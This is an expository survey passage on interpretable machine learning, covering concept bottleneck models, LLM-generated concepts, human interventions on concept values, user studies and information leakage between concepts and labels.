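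Feng and colleagues replace the person's decision with a statistical test. Their program, BC-LLM, keeps a small set of concepts, often about five, each phrased as a question such as whether a doctor's note describes an elderly patient. It removes one concept at a time, shows a language model part of the data and gets suggestions for a replacement. The language model then answers the new question for every case. In the simplest version, the program accepts the replacement with probability

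α = min(1, p_new / p_old)

Here p_new is the probability that the model with the new concept assigns to the labels in the rest of the data, and p_old is the probability that the model with the old concept assigns to them. If the new concept makes those labels twice as probable, the program always accepts it. If it makes them 0.8 times as probable, the program accepts it 80% of the time, which stops the search from settling too early.

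Splitting the data matters because a language model that saw none of it would suggest many irrelevant concepts. If it saw all the data, no independent cases would remain to test its suggestions. Feng and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the procedure finds the true concepts, meaning those that best predict the label, as the amount of data grows, even if the language model's suggestions are poor. A clinician who cares about "smoking status" may instead get "has quit smoking" or "substance use" if either predicts better. Nobody takes part in the search, but clinicians in a hospital project saw the results and found them much easier to interpret and act on than the existing model.

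*GenZ* (Jojic and Jojic, 2025) also involves no people, but it uses its prediction errors to decide what a new concept should describe. The prediction function first divides the items into two groups in the way that would most reduce its errors. GPT-5 receives examples from each group and describes the difference, and GPT-4 applies that description to all the items. The program repeatedly adds five descriptions and removes the two that help least. In a demonstration with the numbers from 0 to 511, the first description separated numbers below 256 from the rest, and eight more reproduced the remaining binary digits.

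On 535 house listings, GenZ predicted prices with a median error of about 12%, compared with 38% for a set of questions that GPT-5 suggested after seeing all the houses and their prices. This result supports Jojic and Jojic's argument that a language model's general knowledge misses patterns particular to a dataset. But 14 of the 23 descriptions in the best model were locations, such as "located in the 92880 zip code", which a buyer can understand without learning what makes houses there expensive.

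GenZ also estimates an error rate for each description:

p = (1/T) Σ [q_t(1 − h_t) + (1 − q_t)h_t]

T is the number of items, h_t is GPT-4's answer for item t (1 for yes and 0 for no), and q_t is the probability that the answer should be yes, given GPT-4's answer and the value being predicted. If every q_t is 0 or 1 and GPT-4's answer differs from q_t for 8 houses out of 100, the error rate p is 0.08. Estimating p keeps unreliable answers from having too much influence. However, p doesn't measure whether GPT-4 understands the description as a person would, because no person has supplied answers. GPT-4 could apply "has a carport" perfectly and still get a high error rate if carports had little to do with the price.

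In *Caption Bottleneck Models*, Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026) predict a picture's class without a list of concepts. A model that takes both images and text writes several captions for each picture. A program removes the class names, and a separate text classifier predicts the class from the captions alone. Afterwards, another program finds phrases whose removal lowers the correct class's score and groups similar phrases into concepts. On a standard set of bird photographs, the classifier was right 76.9% of the time, compared with 84.3% for one recent concept-based model that works from the images.

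No person proposes or accepts anything in this system either. GPT-3.5 rated 92% of the extracted phrases as suitable for their classes. Even the "human intervention" test used a program, which looked up the correct class and added its most important phrase to the caption. Readers can compare a caption with the picture, but they can't use the system to define their own concepts.

*Co-DSL* (2026) gives people more control. A language model drafts reusable concepts for arranging objects in a layout, and people without expertise refine them by inspecting sample arrangements and giving guidance. In a user study, participants worked on two concepts from an expert's short specifications, and four also created a concept of their own. When one user was working on "align", the language model added a setting for equal spacing that nobody had requested, and the user thought it was a good idea and kept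 it. Participants who designed their own concepts realised they wanted some things, such as evenly distributed surrounding objects, only when they saw the first arrangements.

These comments suggest that a draft can help people work out what they want. They also show how a language model can shape a concept. The user who kept the equal spacing may have discovered a real preference or accepted a sensible default. The study could compare the finished concept with the original specification, which an expert had written, but only the participants can say whether the concepts they invented turned out as they meant.

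### What the user saves and what she still has to check

Descriptions save a lot of labelling. The model sketching tool needed one phrase and a few seconds per concept, compared with Pixie's 16 labelled images. A user who changes her mind can also reword the description instead of relabelling her examples.

The risk is that the detector responds to something other than what the description names. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) includes a picture that a model wrongly classified as a barbershop because the concept "a sign that says barbershop" was strongly active, although no such sign was visible. The detector may have responded to other things common in pictures of barbershops. A user who read only the explanation would believe that the model had detected a sign.

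Some descriptions need interpretation by the model. One of GenZ's concepts for predicting viewers' tastes in films was "Includes multiple films starring Tom Hanks". This can be true of a group of films but not of a single film, yet GPT-4 had to answer yes or no for each title. It probably interpreted the description as "stars Tom Hanks", which is sensible but not literal.

Better models will make fewer mistakes of the first kind, but they won't resolve disagreements about what a word should mean. In 75% of cases in the model sketching study, at least one participant disagreed with the majority about whether to remove a meme. Two people with different views of racism who both type "racism" get the same detector. To get different ones, they need to write out how their views differ, as the researchers did when they narrowed "policy-related", or add examples of the cases they disagree about.

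Users also need to check the result, which means doing some labelling after all. To find false alarms, a user can read the examples the detector accepted. Missed cases take much longer to find when a concept is rare. In a random sample from the full collection of memes, only 1.8% involved homophobia. At that rate, a user would have to read about 550 randomly chosen memes to find ten such memes, and ten would give only a rough idea of how many the detector misses.

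## What happens when a person corrects a model's concepts?

A detector that is right about most X-rays will still miss a bone spur on some. A radiologist who notices the mistake can correct it with an intervention, without labelling more examples or rewording a description. Neural networks that predict labels directly from images displaced early models that predicted concepts first. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) showed how to build the concept-first structure into a modern network without losing much accuracy.

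A concept bottleneck model computes f(g(x)), the same two steps as in Lage and Doshi-Velez's hospital model, but here g is a neural network that takes an image as input. Its output, a short list of concept values, is the bottleneck and the only input to f. To build the model, a developer resizes one layer of an existing network to have one neuron per concept, then trains each neuron to match the labels for its concept.

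These labels fix what "bone spur" means, so the user can only correct the values for a particular X-ray. If she counts something as a spur that the labels don't, her correction won't fit what f has learned. Koh and colleagues suggest that models could instead learn concepts by questioning people, but leave this to future work.

### Three ways to train the model

Let L_j measure how far a predicted value of concept j is from its label, and let L_Y measure how far the final prediction is from the true y. In independent training, g learns from the concept labels, and f learns to predict y from the correct concept values:

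g minimises Σ_i Σ_j L_j(g_j(x_i), c_ij)

f minimises Σ_i L_Y(f(c_i), y_i)

Once the model is in use, f receives g's predictions instead of the correct values, including mistakes that it never met in training.

Sequential training fits g in the same way but then trains f on g's predictions:

f minimises Σ_i L_Y(f(g(x_i)), y_i)

This lets f adapt to g's errors. For example, if g often misses small bone spurs, f can learn to give other signs more weight.

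Joint training adjusts both functions at once:

f and g minimise Σ_i [L_Y(f(g(x_i)), y_i) + λ Σ_j L_j(g_j(x_i), c_ij)]

The constant λ sets how much the concept labels matter during training. With a very large λ, joint training amounts to sequential training. As λ approaches 0, the labels lose their influence and the result is an ordinary network. In between, g can learn concept values that differ from the labels if this improves the final prediction.

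Koh and colleagues compared the three methods on two datasets. One has 36,369 records of knee X-rays. The model predicts arthritis severity on a scale from 0 to 3, using ten concepts such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. The other has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 yes-or-no concepts such as wing colour and beak shape. The typical error in the table is the root mean square error, measured in severity grades.

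| Training | X-rays: typical error | Birds: task accuracy | Birds: concept accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 76.0% | 96.6% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 75.7% | 96.6% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 80.1% | 96.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 82.5% | 90.7% |

On the X-rays, using concepts did not reduce accuracy, and the sequential model matched the ordinary network with only about a quarter of the data. On the birds, the independent and sequential models were six to seven percentage points less accurate than the ordinary network, and the joint model closed most of that gap.

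The bottleneck models did better than the ordinary network when the backgrounds changed. Koh and colleagues pasted each species onto one kind of background for training, such as a forest path, and shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network identified 37% of the birds, and the joint bottleneck model identified 52%. Many species share a concept such as "black wing", so it appears against many backgrounds in training, and the bottleneck model is less likely to associate it with any one of them.

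An ordinary network has no concept values to read, so Koh and colleagues measured its concept accuracy by training a linear classifier on its activations for each concept, much as TCAV does. These classifiers are less accurate than a concept bottleneck model, and they don't let a user correct the network's concepts. Even if one detects "bone spur" well, nobody knows how to alter the activations so that only this concept changes.

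### One correction

Suppose that f is a logistic regression that predicts severe arthritis from three concepts: a bone spur, a normal joint space and calcification. The weights are 2, −1 and 1, and the bias is −1.5 (all invented numbers). For one patient, g returns the values (0, 0, 1), so it has found calcification but no bone spur and no normal joint space. The total is

2 × 0 − 1 × 0 + 1 × 1 − 1.5 = −0.5,

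which gives a probability of about 0.38. The radiologist sees a bone spur that g missed and changes the first value to 1. The total rises to 1.5 and the probability to about 0.82. If the hospital treats anything above 0.5 as severe, her correction has changed the result.

The new probability does not show whether a treatment would work. An intervention changes a number inside the model, and the concept may not be a cause of the disease. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which may accompany arthritis without causing it. In that case, giving the model the correct value for swelling would improve its prediction, but reducing the patient's swelling would not affect the arthritis.

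After a person corrects a missed bone spur on one X-ray, the model will probably still miss a similar spur on the next. *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks* (2023) adds a memory of known mistakes. When a new case resembles one of them, the model can warn the user or reuse the earlier correction. People then don't have to repeat the same correction, but a wrong correction could spread to other cases.

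### How much perfect corrections help

In Koh and colleagues' experiments, a simulated user rather than a radiologist replaced the predicted concept values with the labels from the dataset. For the X-rays, it corrected the ten concepts in a fixed order that the researchers had chosen using separate data. The first two corrections reduced the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

The effect of corrections depended on how the model had been trained. The independent model was slightly worse than the other two before any corrections and better than both after all ten. This makes sense because its f had been trained on correct values, which the corrections supplied. In the sequential and joint models, f had adapted to g's mistakes, so correct values were less like its training inputs. A joint model with a very small λ got slightly worse when the simulated user corrected it, because its "concepts"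 had drifted too far from the labels.

In the bird task, the simulated user corrected related concepts together, such as all the wing colours, and went through these groups in random order. The independent and sequential models improved, although a large gain required correcting several groups. The joint model, which had been the most accurate of the three before the corrections, did not improve.

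Corrections helped the joint model less partly because its f received unbounded scores instead of probabilities, and no particular score means "definitely present". Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of the scores in the training data for "present" and the 5th for "absent". When they gave f probabilities instead, corrections worked better, but accuracy without corrections fell from 80.1% to 77.6%. A developer who picks the model with the best accuracy without corrections may therefore pick the one that benefits least from them.

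Later work found more cases in which correcting concept values made predictions worse. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) reports that standard models can make more errors after several corrections, and attributes this to leakage. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) adds a training penalty that limits how much information the concept values can carry, and reports that accuracy then rose with every group of concepts corrected. Both papers used simulated corrections.

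In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, a program raised the score of every concept that the labels marked as present. Accuracy on the bird photographs rose from 76.5% to 83.2%. The program fixed 61% of the errors (about 830 photographs) but also turned 10% of the correct predictions into errors (about 440). Even a user with perfect knowledge of the labels can therefore introduce errors by correcting everything.

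### When a truthful correction is the wrong one

Corrections look more powerful on the bird data than they are. The original concept labels were noisy, so Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same labels by majority vote. For example, if more than half of the crows were labeled as having black wings, all crows were given that label. Correcting a concept therefore also gives the model a hint about the species.

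Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, show that accurate corrections can make predictions worse when every image of a class is labelled with the class's most common concept values. Most black terns in the dataset have black underparts, but a few have white ones. A user who correctly enters "white" for one of these few can push the model towards the wrong species. The prediction improves only if she enters "black", which is false. Shin and colleagues warn that the same labelling practice could be unfair to people. If most physicians in a dataset were white and "race" was one of the concepts, a model might recognise an Asian physician as a physician only when the value for race was wrong.

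Correcting every concept reduced the error to zero on the bird images but left about 29% of predictions wrong on a set of skin photographs. To find out why, Shin and colleagues used artificial data, where they could control what the concepts covered. When they hid half of the concepts that determined the label, about 13% of predictions remained wrong after every available correction, because corrections can only supply information that the concepts cover.

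Corrections can also go wrong when the user can't see part of the object. If a bird's wing is hidden, some researchers set all the wing concepts to 0, as if the wing had no colour. Shin and colleagues tried this on photographs where the model had already predicted every concept correctly, and the error rose to more than seven times its original level. An interface for corrections should therefore offer "can't tell" as well as "yes" and "no", and keep the model's value when the user chooses "can't tell".

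### Choosing which concept to check

A bird expert won't check 112 concepts for each photograph, so it matters which ones she checks first. Shin and colleagues compared several rules for choosing them. Halving the error took 43 corrections when the program chose concepts at random and 12 when it chose those with the least certain predictions. The advantage was smaller when each correction covered a whole group of concepts, such as all the wing colours. Halving the error then required correcting 11 of the 28 groups with random choice and 7 with the uncertainty rule. This second comparison is more realistic, because a person who looks at a wing can see its colour without answering a separate question about each possible colour.

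Uncertainty isn't the only thing to consider. Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models*, give each unchecked concept a score with three parts:

score_i = α·(uncertainty of concept i) + β·(effect on the prediction) − γ·(cost of asking)

The uncertainty is the entropy of the predicted concept value, which is highest when "yes" and "no" are equally likely. The effect is how much the probability of the currently predicted label is expected to change once the answer is known. The program prompts the person for the value of the concept with the highest score, inserts the answer, recalculates the scores and repeats until it has used up its budget. The researchers choose the weights α, β and γ on separate data.

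The effort a person needs to make can differ a good deal between concepts. In chest X-rays, almost anyone can see whether a patient has a medical device attached, while other findings need a radiologist. On the advice of experts, Chauhan and colleagues scored this effort as 1 for very easy concepts, 3 for moderately difficult ones and 10 for very difficult ones. Taking these scores into account gave better results for the same total effort than ignoring them.

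Their formula for the effect has an odd feature. It averages the new probabilities over the possible answers before comparing them with the old one, so changes in opposite directions mostly cancel out. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) uses a score without this problem:

score_k = q_k(1 − q_k) · |h(1) − h(0)| / cost_k

Here q_k is the predicted probability that concept k is present, and h(1) and h(0) are the probabilities of the label if the answer is yes or no.

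In the arthritis example, suppose g's values of 0, 0 and 1 were rounded from probabilities of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.9 (again invented numbers), and f now uses these probabilities directly. The probability of severe arthritis is then 0.52, and it would rise to 0.79 if the radiologist confirmed a bone spur or fall to 0.33 if she ruled one out. The average of these two outcomes, weighted by how likely they are, is 0.51. The effect of her answer would be only about 0.01 by Chauhan and colleagues' formula, although either answer would change the prediction considerably.

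If all questions cost the same, the score from *Measuring What Matters* is 0.24 × 0.45, or about 0.11, for the bone spur and about 0.02 for each of the other two concepts, so the question about the spur would come first. If that question needed a specialist and cost ten times as much as the others, its score would fall to about 0.011, and one of the cheaper questions would come first. The program stops after a set number of questions, or earlier if the prediction is clear enough or no remaining answer could change it.

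Chauhan and colleagues' method did better than asking about concepts in the best fixed order on all three of their datasets, including the birds and the knee X-rays. The size of the gain is unclear. The improvement after five questions is given as 5–10% in the abstract but 20–25% in the results section, with no explanation of the difference.

All the answers again came from stored labels, and one of the paper's examples shows why this is a problem. For a photograph of a bird in shadow with its wings closed, the method asked about the colour under the tail and the shape of the wings. These questions made sense because the model couldn't work out the answers from the picture, but a person couldn't either. The simulated user could answer only because the dataset gives every bird of a species the same labels. Rules that favour uncertain concepts will often ask about whatever is hardest to see,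 so they need a person who has more information than the model, such as a birdwatcher in the field or a doctor with the patient in the room.

### Adaptive methods since 2025

Newer methods also choose concepts separately for each case, and some account for how concepts interact. Shen, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models*, train a few small decision trees to imitate f, the part of the model that predicts labels from concepts. Each path through a tree combines at most three concepts. For a new case, the program finds the paths that apply and ranks them by how much their contributions differ between the possible labels. The user checks the concepts on the highest-ranked path first.

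In one example, a restaurant review praised the food and service but complained about loud music. The model predicted five stars instead of four, partly because it had wrongly detected the concept "customer expectations". The trees put this concept in the first combination to check, and correcting it gave the right rating. The other methods in the comparison never suggested it.

The trees were a little less accurate than the model they imitated (75.9% compared with 79.8% on the birds), but they overtook it once the user had checked three combinations. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that some of this gain comes from replacing f's scores with plain yes-or-no values. Three combinations can contain up to nine concepts, so checking them can take more work than checking three concepts.

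*Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) ranks concepts by how much correcting each would improve the prediction for a given case, then corrects them in that order until the prediction changes. The corrections explain the error, because the model would have predicted the other class with these few values changed. The method is most useful to someone who is investigating a known mistake and already has the correct values.

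*Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) separates the choice of which concept to correct from the method of updating the concept values afterwards. Its models record how concepts vary together, so correcting one concept can also change the model's estimates of others. The simplest update usually gave the best task accuracy, or close to it, while an update that used the estimated spread of the concept values often gave better concept accuracy. The best update therefore depends on whether the user mainly wants the right answer or an accurate description of the case.

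### When the person may be wrong

All these methods assume that the person's answer is correct. *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (2023) collected labels for the bird photographs and let the labelers say how sure they were. It found that existing models had weaknesses in handling uncertain corrections, and that training on uncertain labels may help.

Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025), in *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*, train the model to ask for help only when the person is more likely to be right. For each concept, the model can answer or ask. A wrong answer costs 1. Asking costs λ (a different constant from the one in joint training), plus 1 if the person is wrong. The model should therefore ask when

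(its own chance of error) > λ + (the person's chance of error).

Suppose the model would be wrong about a beak 30% of the time and the person 20% of the time (invented numbers). If λ, the penalty for asking, is 0.05, asking has an expected loss of 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25, which is less than 0.30, so the model should ask. If λ is 0.15, the expected loss of asking rises to 0.35, so the model should answer by itself.

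For one photograph of a sparrow, the trained model queried only five of the 112 concepts, including the underparts, which grass partly covered, and the back, which was barely visible. The answers changed its prediction from the wrong species to the right one. But over the whole set of bird photographs, where the simulated person's mistakes followed real annotators' uncertainty, a version of the model that could not query concepts did just as well.

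Pugnana and colleagues also tested a model on a set of everyday images where the 16 concepts did not distinguish deer from cats, so correcting the concepts could not help it tell the two apart. With no penalty for asking, the model was right 90.7% of the time when it could ask a person only about concepts, and 98.4% when it could also hand the final decision to the person, which it did for about 18% of the images. When a person can simply recognise a deer, asking for the answer uses that knowledge more directly than asking for corrections to the concepts.

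### Doctors and card players

In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025), real people made the corrections. Furby and colleagues' 2026 conference chapter of the same title describes the same 12 doctors and 104 card players, so the two publications count as one piece of evidence.

The 12 doctors specialised in skin disease or were training to do so. Each diagnosed ten photographs with the help of a model that diagnosed 70% of them correctly. They could move a slider for each concept, such as "plaque" or "scale", and watch the model's diagnosis change. The seven who used the sliders were right 78.6% of the time, and the five who didn't were right 78.0% of the time.

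The card players each played 15 games of blackjack, 14 of them with a model that suggested moves. Some saw only the suggestions, some also saw the concepts behind them, such as the total value of their cards, and some could also change the concept values with sliders. Players who saw the concepts made better moves than those who saw only the suggestions (p = 0.042). Changing the concept values did not significantly improve accuracy compared with players who had no sliders (p = 0.27) or players who had sliders but did not use them (p = 0.195).

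Players agreed with the model more often when they had changed a concept, choosing its suggested move 86.7% of the time, compared with 77.1% when they hadn't (p = 0.041). Furby and colleagues conclude that concepts make the model easier to understand, but that this did not lead to a significant gain in accuracy.

The evidence for better understanding is weak. People can agree with a model because they understand it or because they trust it too much, and the researchers found signs of too much trust. In a questionnaire about how well the explanations worked, players with the accurate model gave average scores of 0.74 if they saw no concepts, 0.78 if they saw them, and 0.74 if they could also change them. The significant results come from one-tailed tests, which check for an effect in only one direction. Two-tailed tests would double the p values, and none of these results would then be significant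 at the usual 0.05 level.

The doctors showed the opposite pattern. They agreed with the model's original diagnosis in 81.8% of the cases where they changed nothing, although the model was right only 70% of the time, and in 65.6% of the cases where they used the sliders. Furby and colleagues take this as a sign that the sliders helped the doctors trust the model the right amount. But the doctors probably used the sliders when a diagnosis already looked wrong to them, which would produce the same pattern.

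The doctors' changes usually made the concept values more accurate without improving the model's diagnoses. The researchers suggest that the doctors and the model weighted the concepts differently. The data may also be part of the reason. Shin and colleagues used photographs from the same collection, and their model's error was still 29% after a simulated user corrected every concept. The researchers also counted about half of the doctors' changes and two thirds of the players' as experiments to see how the model would react, not as corrections.

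### Two larger studies

Such small groups can't rule out a moderate benefit. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, ran two much larger studies, with 705 participants and 6,959 decisions in total. In the first, participants judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent, and in the second, which of two sparrow species a photograph showed. Each person judged ten items with one of four kinds of support, assigned at random. The model used six concepts in each study and was correct on eight of the ten items.

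| Support | Emails: people's accuracy | Sparrows: people's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Model's answer | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and concepts that people could change | 83% | 83% |

For the emails, all three kinds of support helped, and none was significantly better than another overall. For the sparrows, only the two versions with concepts were significantly better than no support, but neither was significantly better than the model's answer alone, and being able to change the concepts helped barely more than just seeing them.

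More encouragingly, people in both studies changed wrong concept values more often than right ones. In the sparrow study, they changed 33% of the wrong values and 5% of the right ones. They identified 88% of the birds correctly when they changed at least one value and 79% when they changed none. In the email study, they changed 22% of the wrong values and 9% of the right ones, but their accuracy was about the same whether they changed at least one value (82%) or none (83%).

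About a third of the people who could change concepts never did. Excluding them, accuracy among the rest in the sparrow study was 86%, significantly higher than the 79% of those who saw only the model's answer (p = 0.049). This comparison is no longer fully random, because people who use an optional feature may be more careful. Bogani and colleagues reply that excluding the same kind of people made no difference in the email study, so carefulness alone is unlikely to explain the result. That is a fair point, but carefulness may help more when the answer is visible in the picture.

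The researchers draw three conditions from these results for concept corrections to help: people find the task difficult, can easily tell whether a concept is present, and use the controls. The sparrow study met the first two much better than the email study. People can see whether a sparrow's chest has stripes, but they can reasonably disagree about whether an email applies "time pressure". The two studies also differed in their material and in how familiar the task was, so they can't show which condition matters most.

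Participants in the sparrow study also had an easier task than most real users would. Bogani and colleagues chose photographs in which all six concepts were clearly visible and checked the labels by hand. In the original dataset, a bird photographed from behind can have the label "striped chest". A model for all 200 species would need many more concepts, and people might not have the patience to check them.

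Overall trust in the model did not differ significantly between the kinds of support. However, people who had changed at least one concept agreed less strongly that the system could do the task better than a novice. In the sparrow study, their median rating was 4, compared with 5 among those who saw only the model's answer. The model did in fact do better, with 80% accuracy compared with 73% for unaided participants. Correcting the concepts may have made the model's mistakes clearer to people than its overall accuracy.

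## Does the machine's concept match the person's?

Participants in the sparrow study could correct the model sensibly because the meaning of "striped chest" was obvious. For most concepts, it is harder to establish that the person and the machine mean the same thing, and the match can fail in four ways even when concept accuracy is high. The detector may respond to a property that accompanies the concept, such as a bird's species instead of its wing pattern. The value it returns may contain extra information about the label, which is called leakage. The person may change her mind or answer inconsistently. Finally, different people may mean different things by the same word.

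### Properties that accompany the concept

The bird photographs make it easy for a detector to learn the wrong property. All birds of a species share the same concept labels, so a detector that recognises the species can get the wing pattern right without using the wing. It will also score well on new photographs of the same species, and will fail only on a species with a different combination of features.

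Some concept detectors seem not to rely on the part of the picture that the concept names. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, made saliency maps for individual concept detectors. The maps for "wing pattern" highlighted the whole bird, and no method they tried highlighted the leg for "leg color". *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) reports that different concepts often had similar maps. For example, the maps for brown upperparts, a striped breast and a short bill looked much alike in a photograph of a sparrow. Someone who saw only the map for the striped breast might have thought the detector was using the right part of the picture.

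Saliency maps are weak evidence, since the online workers who used them to judge a network did hardly better than chance. But these results fit what one would expect when every image of a species has the same labels. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) argues that the problem may be the labels rather than the type of model. It recommends labelling each image separately and marking a concept as present only if it is visible there. Even then, training does little to make the detector distinguish concepts that nearly always occur together in the images.

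### How a concept's value can reveal the label

Suppose a model has to tell cats from dogs, and its only concept is "fur" (an invented case). Every animal in the data has fur, so the concept can't help. But the detector returns 0.9 for cats and 0.6 for dogs, and the prediction function has learned

P(cat) = σ(20(c − 0.75)).

The model gives a cat a probability of 0.95 and a dog 0.05, so every prediction is right. Concept accuracy is also perfect, because "fur" scores of 0.9 and 0.6 both count as "present". But a user who reads the explanation still learns nothing about why the model called one animal a cat, since "fur" was present in both.

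She then corrects both values to 1, because both animals certainly have fur. The model now gives each a 0.99 probability of being a cat. If the data contain equal numbers of cats and dogs, these truthful corrections reduce task accuracy from 100% to 50%.

Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, describe a similar case with two concepts. The detector gives cats a slightly higher value for "fur" than for "tail" and does the reverse for dogs. They explain that joint training encourages this because the small distortion barely worsens the fit to the concept labels but greatly improves the fit to the final label. Independent training avoids the problem in the fur example because f is trained only on the correct value, 1, and can learn nothing from it.

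### The first demonstrations

Margeloiu and colleagues found that jointly trained models learned information about the label before the concept layer, and that independent training came closest to the intended behaviour. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that even a detector trained without any knowledge of the final task can encode information about the label.

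Mahinpei and colleagues used two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five", to predict whether handwritten digits were odd or even. They removed all fours and fives from the data, so both concepts were absent from every image and predictions based on them should have been right 50% of the time. They trained the concept detector first and then trained the prediction function on its probabilities, and the predictions were right 69% of the time.

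This happens because a probability also shows how close an image is to the detector's boundary. A nine may look more like a four than a zero does, and so get a higher probability for "is a four", although both probabilities are low. Two such probabilities give each image a rough position, and the prediction function can learn which positions tend to belong to odd digits, even though nobody trained the detector to pass on this information.

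This also means, for example, that the predicted probability of "increased tremors" could be a good guide to Parkinson's disease even if tremors themselves are not.

Leakage gets worse when a relevant concept is missing. In another experiment, the label was positive if at least two of three independent yes-or-no concepts were present, but the model included only two of them. Mahinpei and colleagues measured its performance by AUC, the chance that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one. With the correct values of two concepts, the best possible AUC is 0.875. The jointly trained model reached 0.999 because it had encoded information about the third concept in the values of the other two, each of which predicted the third with an AUC of about 0.75.

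Havasi and colleagues measure how much a concept set leaves out with a completeness score:

C = I(y; c) / I(y; c, x)

Here I is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In the experiment with the missing concept, the label carries one bit. The two known concepts determine the label when they agree, which is half the time, and give no information about it when they differ. They therefore provide half a bit, and C is about 0.5 if the input determines the label. In the fur example, C is 0.

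Their other explanation for leakage is that most detectors predict each concept separately. A detector may give some probability to both "fur" and "scales" for the same animal, although no animal in the data has both. A prediction function can learn to allow for this if it receives the probabilities, but not if it receives only yes-or-no values. Havasi and colleagues therefore pass on only yes-or-no values. To make up for the lost accuracy, they add a detector that uses its earlier predictions when predicting each concept, and a separate channel of unnamed concepts for whatever the named ones don't cover. The user can switch this channel off if she needs an explanation that uses only the named concepts.

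Yes-or-no values don't guarantee safety either. Mahinpei and colleagues found that a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts, defined by random boundaries, could together capture a surprising amount of information about the digits.

### Measuring leakage

With correct labels for the concepts, one can compare what the label owes to the true values and to the predicted ones. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, describes task leakage as the case where

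I(ĉ_j; y) > I(c_j; y),

with ĉ_j as the predicted value of concept j and c_j as the true one. In the fur example, the left side is one bit and the right side is zero. Inter-concept leakage is the same thing between two concepts, for instance if the value of "fur" reveals whether an animal has claws. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures instead how much the probabilities add once the yes-or-no values are known, which also gives one bit for "fur".

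Such quantities are hard to estimate when a model has many concepts with continuous values. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) uses prediction accuracy as a substitute. Its measure, LEAK, ranks the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the label, starting with the least relevant. It then predicts the label from the first concept, the first two and so on, once with the learned values and once with the true ones. LEAK is the average advantage in accuracy of the learned values over the true ones. It is 0 if the learned values never do better, and close to 1 if the learned values of even the irrelevant concepts predict the label.

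A model can score low on leakage without relying on its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* calculates two published measures, one for task leakage and one for leakage between concepts, for four kinds of model. One kind, ECBM, scored only 0.0017 and 0.0000. But ECBM predicts the label directly from the image until someone corrects a concept, so its predictions didn't require extra information in the concept values. Both measures assess only the concept values, so they can't detect that the model bypasses them.

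### A penalty on information

*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, published in February 2026, tries to reduce leakage during training. Its method maximises

I(z; c) + I(c; y) − β·I(x; c),

where z is the network's internal representation of the input and β sets the strength of the penalty. The concept values should say a lot about the label but as little as possible about the rest of the image. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* implements this in two ways, one based on a mathematical bound and the other on an estimate of I(x; c). The table gives its results for a jointly trained model on the bird photographs. The impurity scores measure leakage, so lower is better.

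| | No penalty | Bound | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept accuracy | 95.6% | 96.1% | 95.8% |
| Task accuracy | 70.8% | 72.7% | 72.6% |
| Impurity within single concepts | 4.69 | 2.01 | 2.00 |
| Impurity across the concept set | 66.3 | 62.3 | 62.3 |
| Impurity within single concepts, most predictive half removed | 16.29 | 13.26 | 13.23 |

The penalty more than halved the leakage within single concepts but reduced it only a little across the whole set. It also slightly improved both kinds of accuracy. Removing the most useful half of the concepts had a much larger effect than the penalty, which suggests that people who want to avoid leakage should first look for missing concepts.

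The gains also varied between models and datasets. An independently trained model with yes-or-no values went only from 3.77 to 3.58 or 3.69, well within the variation between runs. On a set of animal photographs, task accuracy hardly changed for most models and fell for some. On a third dataset, which contained everyday objects, task accuracy rose from 79.7% to as much as 86.0% for the jointly trained model.

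It is not clear that the penalty works for the reason given. It should have reduced the information that the concept values contain about the image, but the values contained more of it in the models with the penalty than in ordinary concept bottleneck models. The paper explains that ordinary models discard useful information along with the rest. The formula also allows some leakage. In the fur example, the leaked bit adds 1 through the second term and, with the paper's β of 0.5, subtracts only 0.5 through the third. Training also requires the values to match the concept labels, and this must be much of what pulls the 0.6 for dogs back towards 1.

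### A case for allowing some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that researchers should not try to remove all leakage. Real concept sets are nearly always incomplete, so a model that uses only those concepts will often be too inaccurate to be useful. He calls leakage benign if the extra information makes up for what the concepts lack and stays separate from the part of the model that a correction changes. To encourage benign leakage, he adds a training term that measures how well the model predicts the label after someone has corrected every concept.

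Espinosa Zarlenga tested this on the bird photographs with only 22 concepts. One model received the 22 concept values and 500 other numbers with no assigned meaning. It identified 73.3% of the birds, while an independently trained model that had only the concepts identified 47.6%. The two models predicted the concepts about equally well, and the first model's accuracy rose when a simulated user corrected its concept predictions. For each species, he also compared the five inputs with the largest weights in each model. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, about as many as for two concept-only models trained from different random starts. Without the extra training term, only 2.0 were the same.

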